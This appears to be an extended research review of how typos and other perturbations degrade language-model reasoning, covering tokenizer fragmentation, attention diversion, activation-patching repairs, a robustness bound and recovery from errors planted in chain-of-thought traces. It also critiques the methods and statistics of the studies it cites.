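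In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the internal states of nine open-weight models to estimate how probable the correct answer already was at each step of a trace, and compared this with whether the text had stated the answer yet. The internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatched steps, the text continued reasoning although the internal estimate had almost stopped changing. The categories of mismatch overlap, so a step can fall into more than one.

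Many of those late steps seem to do little. Replacing their text changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, well within chance, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps did more harm. Cutting a trace off at one of these late steps also gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. So only some parts of a trace matter, and if an internal answer has settled by the third step, that may be because of what the model wrote in the first two.

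A typo that garbles only late steps, after the answer has settled, lowers the trace's quality score without making a wrong answer more likely, which would weaken any link between overall quality and accuracy. Similarly, a right answer after a visibly damaged trace refutes the strict claim only if the damage came before the answer settled. An evaluator can check this by swapping the first and second halves of a trace separately. If the early steps account for nearly all of the indirect effect, the judge should score only those steps.

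## Finding where the damage enters the model

Swapping traces can show whether a misreading reaches the answer through the written reasoning, but not where the misreading began. Zhu and colleagues looked for its origin by tracing the effect of typos from the tokenizer, which cuts the prompt into tokens, through the model's attention, and on to the final answer. They propose that a typo makes the tokenizer split a word into unusual tokens (fragmentation) and that these tokens draw attention away from the rest of the prompt (attention diversion).

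### Typos compared with filler words

The main experiments used four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. Besides GSM8K, the models answered BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), PIQA (choosing the better of two ways to do an everyday task) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a description). The table averages the four models' results at 10% severity and gives the losses in percentage points.

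| Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Keyboard noise | Swapped characters | Filler words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 85.9% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 0.1 |
| PIQA | 79.7% | 16.3 | 16.2 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 61.6% | 13.6 | 14.9 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K | 68.6% | 12.9 | 24.2 | 0.4 |

Adding filler words makes the prompt longer without changing its other words, and it lowers accuracy by less than a point on every benchmark. So the harm seems to come from the misspelling rather than the extra text.

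Zhu and colleagues also conclude that multi-step reasoning is the most vulnerable. That is true of swapped characters, but at this severity keyboard noise lowered accuracy more on PIQA and HellaSwag, which don't require long calculations, than on GSM8K.

### From typo to fragments to attention

A tokenizer might split the misspelling "hlaf" into the tokens "h" and "laf". Zhu and colleagues measure fragmentation as the number of new tokens a perturbation introduces, divided by the number of tokens in the clean prompt. Keyboard noise in 10% of the words gave a fragmentation of 0.039, compared with 0.015 for filler, averaged over the four models' tokenizers on BoolQ and GSM8K.

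They then measured the diversion ratio, the share of the model's attention that goes to corrupted tokens. With swaps in 30% of the words, it was 53% for Qwen3.5-9B, 30% for Gemma-2-9B, 21% for Mistral-7B and 17% for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports that the ratio often exceeds the corrupted tokens' share of the prompt, though Llama's 17% doesn't look disproportionate when 30% of the words contain typos. In Llama, which has 32 layers, or stages of computation, the diversion was strongest in the middle layers and again near the last ones.

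One GSM8K problem illustrates the proposed sequence. Keyboard noise lengthened the question from 48 to 63 tokens, and 67% of Llama's attention in layers 12 to 15 went to fragments. The model answered 4 instead of 14, copying a number from the question. The example is extreme, because Llama's average diversion ratio under the same kind and severity of noise was about 8%.

The amount of diverted attention also predicts the harm poorly. With swaps in 10% of the words, the ratio was 31% for Qwen and 10% for Llama, yet both lost about 28 points on GSM8K. (Qwen combines attention with another mechanism, so its ratio is not strictly comparable.) Llama diverted more attention on BoolQ than on GSM8K but lost only about 8 points on BoolQ. If diverted attention were the main cause of wrong answers, more of it should generally have led to larger losses.

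### The length control

Typos fragment the prompt and lengthen it. To separate the two effects, Zhu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same 500 GSM8K problems in five versions, one of which was padded with neutral words to match the token count of the misspelt prompts.

| Version | Average tokens | Fragmentation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 59 | 0.000 | 69.4% |
| Filler words | 63 | 0.010 | 68.6% |
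| Neutral padding | 62 | 0.010 | 66.2% |
| Keyboard noise | 62 | 0.080 | 64.2% |
| Swapped characters | 62 | 0.079 | 68.2% |

Keyboard noise produced eight times as much fragmentation as padding of the same length, and accuracy was lower with the noise. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that fragmentation does harm beyond the effect of length. But the accuracy difference is only 2 points, or 10 problems out of 500. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points. Using the same problems in both versions should reduce the standard error, but the paper gives no interval for this comparison.

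The results for swapped characters don't fit this explanation. Swaps fragmented the prompts as much as keyboard noise did, but accuracy with swaps was higher than with padding and only 1.2 points below the clean score. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this exception and conclude that the amount of fragmentation alone doesn't determine how much accuracy drops.

A larger problem is that the row contradicts the paper's main results. The same model at the same severity scored 42.0% on GSM8K with swapped characters in the main results, 26 points lower than in the length control, although its clean scores were almost identical (69.8% and 69.4%). With keyboard noise, it scored 51.8% in the main results and 64.2% in the control. Chance can't explain such large gaps with 500 problems or more. The prompts or the placement of the typos may have differed. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the length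 control is weak evidence about fragmentation, although the filler results still show that a few extra words do little harm.

A broader estimate comes from a regression on 4,160 cases that a model had answered correctly on the clean prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in fragmentation multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by 1.93, or by 2.84 after controlling for the change in token count. The cases covered four levels of typo severity, though, and the regression didn't control for severity. Harsher typos produce more fragments, but they also garble more letters and affect more numbers, so the regression can't show that fragmentation itself caused the errors.

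### Fragments without misspellings

A typo changes both the letters and the tokens, but in *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed only the tokens. They spelt every word correctly but gave it to the model in unusual pieces, such as "c" and "at" for "cat". The table shows the points lost on GSM8K when they split the words at random or into single characters.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Random pieces | Single characters |
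|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.3% | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 11.7 | 16.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 23.1 | 35.8 |

Fragmentation can therefore lower accuracy without any misspelling. But splitting the whole prompt into single characters lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 16.0 points, whereas swaps in a tenth of the words lowered it by 27.8 in Zhu and colleagues' main results. The comparison is rough, because the two studies' setups differ enough to leave a 12-point gap between their normal accuracies, but it suggests that the wrong letters cause much of the harm.

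English may also be an easy case. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) reports similar tests in many languages. On average, Gemma-3-12B lost about 10% of its normal performance, Qwen3-8B about 11% and Llama-3.1-8B about 24%. The models were significantly more sensitive in languages whose words normally break into more tokens.

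Another control by Zhu and colleagues counts against fragmentation as the whole explanation. They gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 GSM8K problems containing the kind of character confusions that text-scanning software makes. When 20% of the words contained these errors, fragmentation was 0.154 and accuracy fell only from 95% to 93%. Swapping characters in 10% of the words caused less than a third as much fragmentation (0.048), but accuracy fell to 79%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the scanning errors break words into pieces the model has often seen, and they conclude that fragmentation is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

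Fragmentation isn't necessary for a typo to do damage either. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, another ordinary number, which the paper describes as too short to fragment. Typos in numbers were the best predictor of failure on GSM8K, so fragmentation can't explain some of the most damaging ones.

### Attention to fragments can be repair

A model that attends heavily to "h" and "laf" may be distracted by the fragments, or it may be putting the word back together. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models put words back together. They gave three models correctly spelt questions split into single characters and checked whether the original words reappeared in the models' internal states. In Gemma-2-9B, about 96% of the words did.

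The researchers then removed the rebuilt words from the internal states, and accuracy fell substantially when they did this from the early layers on. Blocking attention between a word's characters in those layers also reduced both rebuilding and accuracy. At least some attention to fragments is therefore useful, although these questions contained no wrong letters.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) did use misspellings. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". As a control, the researchers split correctly spelt words into as many tokens as the misspelt ones. They then looked for attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, whose behaviour changed with typos but not with the splits alone. The heads that changed most spread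 their attention more widely over the context. This would be expected if a model were using the surrounding words to work out the misspelt one, but Tsuji and colleagues caution that their method can't distinguish parts that fix typos from parts that typos have damaged.

Zhu and colleagues tested the role of this attention by reducing it. Accuracy fell by up to 31 points on GSM8K, and they conclude that models rely on the fragments to reconstruct the intended text. But the test reduced attention to any token whose internal representation was far from the average, which could include intact but important tokens, such as numbers. The size of the loss may therefore be weak evidence of how much models rely on fragments in particular.

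### Restoring attention, content or both

The paper's most informative experiment repairs the reading of a misspelt prompt from inside the model. Zhu and colleagues ran each model on the clean and misspelt versions of 100 GSM8K problems, with swaps in 10% of the words. During the misspelt run, they replaced one or both of two things with values from the clean run:

- the attention pattern, meaning how much weight each token gives to the others
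- the token content, meaning the list of numbers that represents each token when it enters the network

A misspelt prompt has more tokens than a clean one, so a program first matched the two sequences. If "hlaf" had become two fragments, both received the content of "half". The measure of success is

recovery = (accuracy after restoration − accuracy with typos) / (clean accuracy − accuracy with typos)

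A recovery of 100% means accuracy returned to its clean level, and a negative value means the intervention lowered accuracy further. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost to typos | 34 | 24 | 22 | 14 |
| Attention restored | −41% (−88 to −8) | −25% (−87 to 10) | −59% (−164 to −3) | −164% (−625 to −64) |
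| Content restored | 56% (24 to 88) | 25% (−8 to 56) | −27% (−100 to 15) | 21% (−100 to 83) |
| Both restored | 71% (41 to 103) | 54% (17 to 94) | 45% (9 to 79) | −50% (−300 to 18) |

For Llama, clean content recovered about 19 of the 34 lost points, and clean content with clean attention recovered about 24. With clean attention alone, the model lost another 14 points. Zhu and colleagues explain that attending to the right place in the prompt is useless if the token there is corrupted, as when "half" becomes "hlaf". They conclude that a typo damages content and attention together, and that repairing only one isn't enough.

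The intervals are too wide to say how much each repair contributes. They are widest for Qwen because recovery is measured as a share of the accuracy drop, and Qwen's drop was only 14 points, so a few answers either way change the percentage a lot. Restoring both gave a clearly positive recovery in the other three models, but the true value could be anywhere from about a tenth of the drop to nearly all of it.

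The evidence that the two repairs need each other also depends heavily on the harm from restoring attention alone. The interaction is the recovery from both repairs together minus the recovery from each repair alone. For Llama, it is 71 − (−41) − 56, or 56 percentage points, and 41 of those come from that harm. Adding clean attention to clean content raised Llama's recovery by only 15 percentage points, or about five problems in 100.

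Part of the harm may be a side effect of the method, since a model doesn't normally combine the attention pattern of one prompt with the tokens of another. The researchers confirmed that their procedure changed nothing when the prompt had no typos, which rules out some programming errors but not this mismatch. A useful control would be to transfer attention between two harmless versions of a problem, such as a clean one and one with filler words, and measure how much accuracy the transfer itself removes.

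### Typos in text that doesn't matter

Zhu and colleagues compared typos in needed text with typos in irrelevant text, which tests attention diversion more directly. Attention shifted to the fragments in both cases, but accuracy fell by 21.0 points (95% interval 14.5 to 28.0) with typos in needed text and by only 2.5 points (−1.2 to 6.2) with typos in irrelevant text.

Typos in an irrelevant sentence did little or no harm, so fragments don't cause many errors just by drawing attention away from everything else. The harm seems to depend on whether a typo destroys information that the model needs and can't get elsewhere.

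Irrelevant text can lower accuracy even when it contains no typos. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that irrelevant sentences without numbers barely changed most models' accuracy, while sentences with numbers often led to wrong answers. If the irrelevant sentences in Zhu and colleagues' test contained numbers, typos may have made them less distracting, which could have hidden some harm from diverted attention. Repeating the test with irrelevant sentences that contain no numbers would show whether this happened.

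### Does restoring the tokens show that "the reasoning is intact"?

In a last test, Zhu and colleagues replaced the tokens of every misspelt word with those of the clean word. Accuracy returned to the clean level in all four models. They argue that accuracy would not have recovered if the typos had damaged the model's reasoning instead of its input, and conclude that "the reasoning is intact and the damage is confined to the token sequence".

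The test's result was almost guaranteed. Replacing "hlaf" with the tokens of "half" throughout a prompt recreates the clean prompt, and these models always output their most likely next token, so they should give the same answers as they did to the clean prompt. Zhu and colleagues say that the recovery is true by construction, but they still treat it as diagnostic.

Rerunning the model on the clean prompt can't distinguish the three routes to a wrong answer, because all three predict full recovery. Suppose the model reads "hlaf", writes a trace that leaves out the second halving and answers 8. With the clean prompt, it writes a new trace with both halvings and answers 4. The test replaces the trace along with the prompt, so the model would recover if the wrong answer had come entirely from the faulty trace. It would also recover if the error had bypassed the trace, or if a garbled reading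 had damaged the trace and the answer separately.

"Intact" could describe either the model's ability to reason or the trace it writes. A typo in one prompt leaves the ability intact, since it doesn't change the model's parameters and the model can solve the clean problem a moment later. The trace written from the misspelt prompt may still be wrong, and Romanou and colleagues' claim is about that trace. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity in research on perturbations. In most studies, a wrong answer could mean that the core operation failed or that a surrounding skill failed, such as resolving an ambiguity or ignoring a distraction.

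The result confirms that the damage originates in the prompt. To find out whether it reaches the answer through the trace, an experimenter would need the condition from the four-way test that pairs a clean prompt with a perturbed trace.

### Fragile Reasoning: changes without typos

Han and colleagues studied changes other than misspellings. Of their 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, 341 differ only in the characters' names and 336 only in the format of the numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the changed version.

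| Model | All flips | Names changed | Number format changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

Changing "$5" to "5 dollars" has a higher flip rate than many typos. This doesn't show that it lowers accuracy more, because a flip rate ignores problems that a model got wrong at first and right after the change. Such corrections may be common when only names change. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) generated many variants of GSM8K problems. When only the names were new, models' original accuracy was close to the middle of the range of their scores on the variants. New numbers lowered accuracy more.

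The rate for number formats is also surprisingly high. Since a flip requires a correct answer to the original problem, Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63.1% of those originals. Zhu and colleagues measured 39.7% accuracy on GSM8K for a later version of the same model. The subset may have been easier or the prompt better, but Han and colleagues don't report the clean accuracies needed to check.

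One way to find where two versions of a problem diverge inside a model is to compare the tokens each layer would predict if the computation stopped there. In pairs that flipped, the predictions first differed about two layers earlier than in pairs that didn't: at layer 9.1 instead of 11.6 in Mistral, 13.0 instead of 14.7 in Llama, and 17.2 instead of 19.5 in Qwen. This timing only weakly predicted flips. Given one flipped and one stable pair, choosing the one that diverged earlier would identify the flipped pair 54% to 61% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

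Han and colleagues then took 60 flipped problems per model and copied internal states from the run on the original problem into the run on the changed one, at the positions where the tokens differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 cases for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen. They infer that the damage passes through a narrow stretch of the network in Llama but spreads through many parts in the other two.

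Another of their results suggests caution. Switching off a single layer's attention restored the right answer in 24 of Qwen's 60 cases, and switching off a single layer's feed-forward network did so in 29. It is odd that removing a component helped so often when clean internal states never did. A problem counted as recovered if the intervention worked at any layer, so each problem had 28 chances. Some of these answers may also have been so finely balanced that almost any disturbance could change them. Applying the same interventions to problems whose answers hadn't flipped would show how often they change an answer by accident.

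### Which route the findings favour

These experiments suggest that the damage starts when the model misreads the prompt. Restoring the representation of the prompt recovered some of the lost accuracy in three of Zhu and colleagues' four models, and typos did serious harm only in text that the solution needed. This fits the shared-damage route, in which the misreading affects both the trace and the answer. It fits the trace route equally well, because a model that has misread "hlaf" may write the misreading into its trace and take its answer from the trace.

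The shared-damage and trace routes differ in what happens after the misreading, but neither study separates them. Zhu and colleagues scored the final answers without checking whether the traces recovered too. Han and colleagues examined the model at the point where it gives its answer, and they acknowledge that the changes may also have affected earlier reasoning steps. For the same reason, the bypass route, in which a sound trace precedes a wrong answer, remains possible.

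How much of the damage passes through the written reasoning probably depends on the task. When GPT-4o answered 100 PIQA questions directly, without chain-of-thought prompting, keyboard noise lowered its accuracy from 91% to 76%. It wrote no reasoning before answering, so accuracy can drop without a corrupted trace. On clean GSM8K problems, GPT-4o scored 42% with direct answers and 90% when it wrote out its steps. Since most of its success there depends on the written steps, a misread quantity would probably affect the answer through them.

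## Following an error through the later reasoning steps

A reasoning model that misreads a word in the first line of its trace can still reach the right answer. It may write hundreds more lines, and any of them may correct the mistake or build on it. If later lines usually correct such errors, reasoning can protect a model even after a typo has damaged part of the trace. That would count against the strict claim that reasoning helps only when it is intact.

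### A mathematical bound

In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat reasoning as one operation that a model repeats. The model's state is a list of numbers that summarizes the reasoning so far, and each step computes the next state from the current state and the prompt. The change to the prompt has size δ. The error at any point is the distance between the state the model reaches from the clean prompt and the state it reaches from the perturbed one.

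Their main assumption, Lipschitz continuity, limits how much a step can magnify a difference:

error after a step ≤ γ × (error before it) + *C* × δ

Here γ is the largest share of an existing error that can survive a step, and *C* × δ is the most that the perturbed prompt can add during a step. They also assume that γ is below 1, so that old errors shrink. Applying the rule *K* times gives

error after *K* steps ≤ γᴷ × (starting error) + *C* × δ × (1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹)

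As *K* grows, the first term approaches 0 and the sum in brackets approaches 1 / (1 − γ), so the bound approaches *C* × δ / (1 − γ). For example, if γ is 0.5 and the prompt adds 1 at each step, the bound approaches 2.

| Steps taken | Bound, starting from an error of 10 | Bound, starting from no error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.875 |
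| No limit | 2 | 2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a longer trace can tolerate a larger perturbation. Suppose the answer stays the same as long as the error is no more than 3, and that halving the perturbation halves every number in the middle column. Then the full perturbation leaves the answer unchanged after three steps, but after one step the perturbation must be half as large. They also conclude that no amount of reasoning removes the effect completely, since the bound never falls below 2.

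The first conclusion doesn't follow from the paper's definitions. The bound falls only if the error starts above its final level, as in the middle column. But in the paper's model, the state is zero before the first step whatever the prompt, so the starting error is also zero and the right-hand column applies. The proof replaces the starting error with the error after the first step, written as *A* × δ. For the bound to fall, *A* would have to be larger than *C* / (1 − γ), but the Lipschitz assumption means *A* can't exceed *C*. Under these assumptions, the guarantee gets slightly weaker with each step.

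The second conclusion is sounder, but the mathematics shows only that long reasoning can't guarantee a full recovery. An upper limit on the damage doesn't prove that any damage remains. A model that immediately worked out every typo and then ignored it would satisfy the same inequality with no error.

Wang and colleagues tested their conclusions on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using MATH (competition problems), GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their perturbations were 11 to 29 wordings of the instructions, which are closer to paraphrases than to typos. They measured how much the answers to a question varied across these wordings, on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 1 (all different). They also told the models to reason in an exact number of steps, from 1 to 16. As that number rose, the variation fell at first and then levelled off.

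This pattern matches both conclusions, but the bound doesn't explain the fall. The models didn't always follow the instruction, so the analysis used the number of steps they actually wrote. It also pooled all the models and datasets. Stronger models tend to write more steps and give more consistent answers, which could produce the fall even if extra steps made no difference. Nor does consistency show that the answers are correct, since a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

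The evidence for γ is weak too. The fitted values were below 1 for every model and dataset, but the fit assumes that the error always equals the bound. The values were 0.87 to 0.90 for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and 0.01 to 0.48 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Errors should therefore fade much more slowly in the reasoning model, yet its answers varied less on all three datasets. A smaller *C* could explain this, but Wang and colleagues don't report *C*.

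If a trace leaves out the second halving in the juggler problem, the model either corrects the omission or carries on without correcting it. The omission doesn't shrink by half at each step, the way a distance between two states can. Experiments that plant errors in traces test this more directly.

### Seven edits to correct traces

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the reasoning traces of nine open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition maths problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each correct trace at about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made an edit at the cut without changing the prompt, and had the same model continue from there eight times.

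The table lists the edits and how much they changed the length of the trace, based on the published figures for each model.

| Edit | What the model found in its trace | Median change in length | Mean change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | One valid step by another model | +6% | +50% |
| Paraphrase | All its reasoning so far in new words | −37% | +28% |
| Random characters | A last step made unreadable | +18% | +86% |
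| Wikipedia text | An unrelated paragraph in place of the last step | +158% | +229% |
| Wrong step | One faulty step by another model | +16% | +58% |
| False fact | An invented mathematical statement | +20% | +64% |
| Unrelated reasoning | The start of reasoning about another topic | +35% | +96% |

Von Recum and colleagues count a model as having recovered from an edit when at least five of its eight continuations reach the right answer. By this measure, most models nearly always recovered from most edits, and the smallest model did worst.

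Larger models also coped better with repeated errors. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps into the model's reasoning, starting 30% of the way through. The model wrote a paragraph of its own between one wrong step and the next. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

| Model | One wrong step | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% |
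| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 94.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% |

Recovery depends more on the model that continues the trace than on the one that began it. When QwQ-32B continued edited traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it recovered in 97.1% of cases, compared with 99.3% for its own traces. The smaller model recovered in 67.1% of cases with QwQ-32B's traces and 65.3% with its own.

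Edits near the start did more harm than later ones. One likely reason is that a trace cut at 10% contains little correct work for the model to rely on, whereas one cut at 90% contains most of the solution and perhaps the answer.

### Does doubt cause the recovery?

After an edit, the models often wrote something like "Wait, no, that's not quite right". Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after an edit expressed doubt. In unedited traces, 15.3% of sentences did. The share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share of doubtful sentences was slightly higher in traces that later reached the right answer.

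Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. Only 7.6% of the sentences after a paraphrase expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit, even though a paraphrase should introduce no error. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that rewording removes hesitant phrases, and that the model then continues in the same confident style and checks itself less.

That is plausible, but the paraphrases may also have lost content. GPT-5.1 compared 100 paraphrases in each subject with the originals and rated 93% of the maths ones and 92% of the logic ones as equivalent. Paraphrasing also changed the whole trace up to the cut, while the other edits changed only the end.

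A more direct test was to add the word "Wait" after the edit. On logic problems edited at the 10% mark, this raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points after unrelated reasoning, but by only about 1 point after a wrong step or a false fact. Many models already recovered from those errors almost every time, so there was little room for improvement. Still, adding "Wait" most clearly helped models return to the topic. A misread typo leaves the model on topic with a plausible mistake, so "Wait" may do little to correct it.

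### What recovery costs

Recovery can make a trace much longer. Inserting Wikipedia text lengthened traces by more than 200% on average, regardless of where it was inserted. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with growth of 665%, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, with 625%, account for much of that average. The median model's traces grew by 158%.

Phi-4-reasoning-plus also distorts the other averages. Its traces grew by 404% even after a correct step, so repairing errors can't explain most of its extra text. For a wrong step or a false fact, the median increase was 16% to 20%, a modest amount of extra text for reaching a right answer.

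After paraphrasing, seven of the nine models produced shorter traces than they had originally, and accuracy fell. A shorter trace may therefore be a bad sign, though a longer one doesn't prove that the model repaired an error.

### Errors that models accept

Smaller models recover far less often than larger ones from a wrong calculation in a solution they are given. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models GSM8K problems and part of a reference solution to finish. They changed the supplied solution in five ways, testing each change on 100 problems. The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the unchanged solution.

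| Change | Example | Average of 13 models | Ministral 3B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 42 + 14 = 54 | 18.0 | 58 | 7 |
| Changed units | 9,600 seconds instead of 160 minutes | 8.6 | 33 | 8 |
| False opinion | "The problem author thinks" 14 − 12 = 4 | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Skipped steps | The solution jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 2.2 | 15 | 0 |
| Extra remarks | Irrelevant facts between correct steps | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |

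In one problem, the supplied solution stated that 42 + 14 = 54 buttons. GPT-4o-mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. Given a similar error in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed it out, redid the sum and answered correctly. Across all problems with wrong calculations, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 98% to 73%, while Gemini 3 Flash's barely changed.

Model size helped most against wrong calculations. In a regression across the models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of accuracy that models kept after a wrong calculation by about 19 percentage points. The gain was 6.5 points for changed units. It was 3 points or less for the other changes, mainly because even small models handled those well. These estimates are rough because Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the commercial models.

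The results for changed units need caution because the supplied steps were still correct, and some questions didn't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds might have been right but counted as wrong. An earlier version of *Fragile Thoughts* also reported losses of 20% to 30% for the largest models, while the revised version reports losses of 1 to 8 points. With 100 problems per change, a difference of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance.

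Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report even larger losses in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*. They used problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. They took a model's correct final write-up, removed the sentences that openly gave the answer, and placed the rest at the start of the model's trace. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue.

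| Model | Accuracy after the correct version | Accuracy after the altered version |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.8% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.4% | 37.0% |

The altered version gives the model a nearly complete solution with a wrong result, so the model may copy that result. This isn't much like an early mistake, though Liao and colleagues describe it as a minor change to the first step. Copying the right result may also have raised accuracy after the correct version. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote only 18% more text after the altered version, so it probably didn't rework the problem very often.

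Final accuracy was about 40 points lower when the first step of a freely written trace pointed to a wrong answer. Question difficulty could explain part of this gap but probably not all of it, since the gap was still 33 points among the easiest questions.

Liao and colleagues' benchmark, LaBoR, uses more natural errors. It pairs 53 competition questions with unedited, flawed first steps from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Most of the eight models scored between 3.7 and 11.4 points lower than when they saw the question alone, while the largest, Qwen3-235B, showed no drop. The benchmark overrepresents errors that are hard to recover from, because it includes only flawed steps from which two models had failed to recover. However, even the best model solved only 47.2% of the questions, so there was little accuracy to lose.

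### Why the results differ

Larger models recovered better in all three studies, but size can't explain the whole disagreement. The same model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, was right 94.2% of the time after a wrong step in a logic problem and 28.5% of the time after an altered solution to an AIME problem. All nine models had already solved the logic problems, and a model that can easily solve a problem again has a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

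Training probably also matters. In *Fragile Thoughts*, a wrong calculation lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 96% to 61%. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1, was right 95.0% of the time after a wrong step in the logic problems. However, the tasks differ, and Llama 3.1 received the flawed solution as part of a request, whereas for R1-Distill-Llama-8B the error appeared in its own trace. Li, Shi and Li showed that this difference in placement alone can change how often a model follows a trace by 30 points or more.

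The kind of error matters because some errors are easy to notice. A paragraph about the American Civil War in the middle of an algebra problem is obviously out of place, but an incorrect total of "54" looks as reasonable as the correct "56" until the model redoes the sum. If the final result is altered, there is no later step that might reveal the mistake.

An error's position seems to matter mainly because it affects how much correct work comes before the error and how many later steps depend on it. The flaws in *Fragile Thoughts* came at the end of the supplied text but still greatly reduced small models' accuracy, because the rest of the calculation used the wrong number. A misread typo is a hard case because it usually enters early, when the trace contains little correct work, and because it looks plausible.

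### When the prompt is damaged too

All three studies left the question unchanged, so a model could always reread it. Models recover this way in the examples from von Recum and colleagues. After a false statement about multiplying by 9, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote "The problem says that" and set up the correct relationship again. A model with "hlaf" in its prompt finds the same misspelled word when it rereads the question. If it misread the word the first time, it may misread it again and take the repeated reading as confirmation.

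The bound captures this difference, despite its other problems. With a clean prompt, δ is zero, so an error of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, and eventually to almost nothing. A perturbed prompt can add new error at each step.

A hypothetical example shows how this could affect a recovery rate. Suppose 100 traces begin with the same misreading, and at each later step the model corrects half of the traces that are still wrong. With a clean prompt, about 3 are still wrong after five steps, so the recovery rate is 97%. If the typo is still in the prompt, and at each step the model misreads it again in a tenth of the correct traces, about 18 are wrong after five steps. The number never falls below about 17, however long the model reasons.

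Recovery rates from edited traces may also overstate protection because a planted error usually conflicts with the prompt or the earlier reasoning, which gives the model evidence that it is wrong. A misreading caused by a typo may be consistent with both.

A recovery rate also can't show whether reasoning protects against perturbations, because it doesn't include a comparison with direct answers. If typos cause a misreading in 20% of traces and the model recovers from three quarters of them, it still loses 5 points of accuracy. If its direct answers also lose 5 points, reasoning has provided no protection.

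The overstatement may be small for typos that are easy to decipher. A model that begins its trace by restating the question correctly can refer back to that clean copy, even though the prompt still contains "hlaf" instead of "half". Some planted errors, such as a paragraph from Wikipedia, are also more disruptive than anything a typo is likely to cause.

An evaluator can measure how much recovery depends on a clean prompt by following one known error, rather than exchanging whole traces between prompts. The evaluator takes a trace in which the model missed the second halving because of "hlaf", cuts it just after the mistake, and has the model continue it several times under each prompt, clean and perturbed. As a control, the evaluator does the same with an arithmetic slip unrelated to the typo, such as 16 / 2 = 6. If the perturbed prompt lowers recovery from the misreading but not from the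 slip, then correcting the misreading depends on having a clean prompt.

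## Deciding when reasoning can be relied on

Chain-of-thought prompting reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy drop by less than half a point. In other models, and with other kinds of noise, the effect of reasoning ranges from clear protection to apparent harm. Averaging these results would not help anyone choose a setting, so it makes sense to treat misleading text, typos, and faulty material from documents and tools as separate cases.

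### Misleading text in code

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of reasoning protecting accuracy. It tested 17 models on 1,279 questions about short Python programs. The main task was to work out what a program returns. The researchers changed how the programs looked but not what they computed, for example by adding false remarks. On average, the models lost 23.2% of their accuracy when they answered directly and 13.8% with chain-of-thought prompting.

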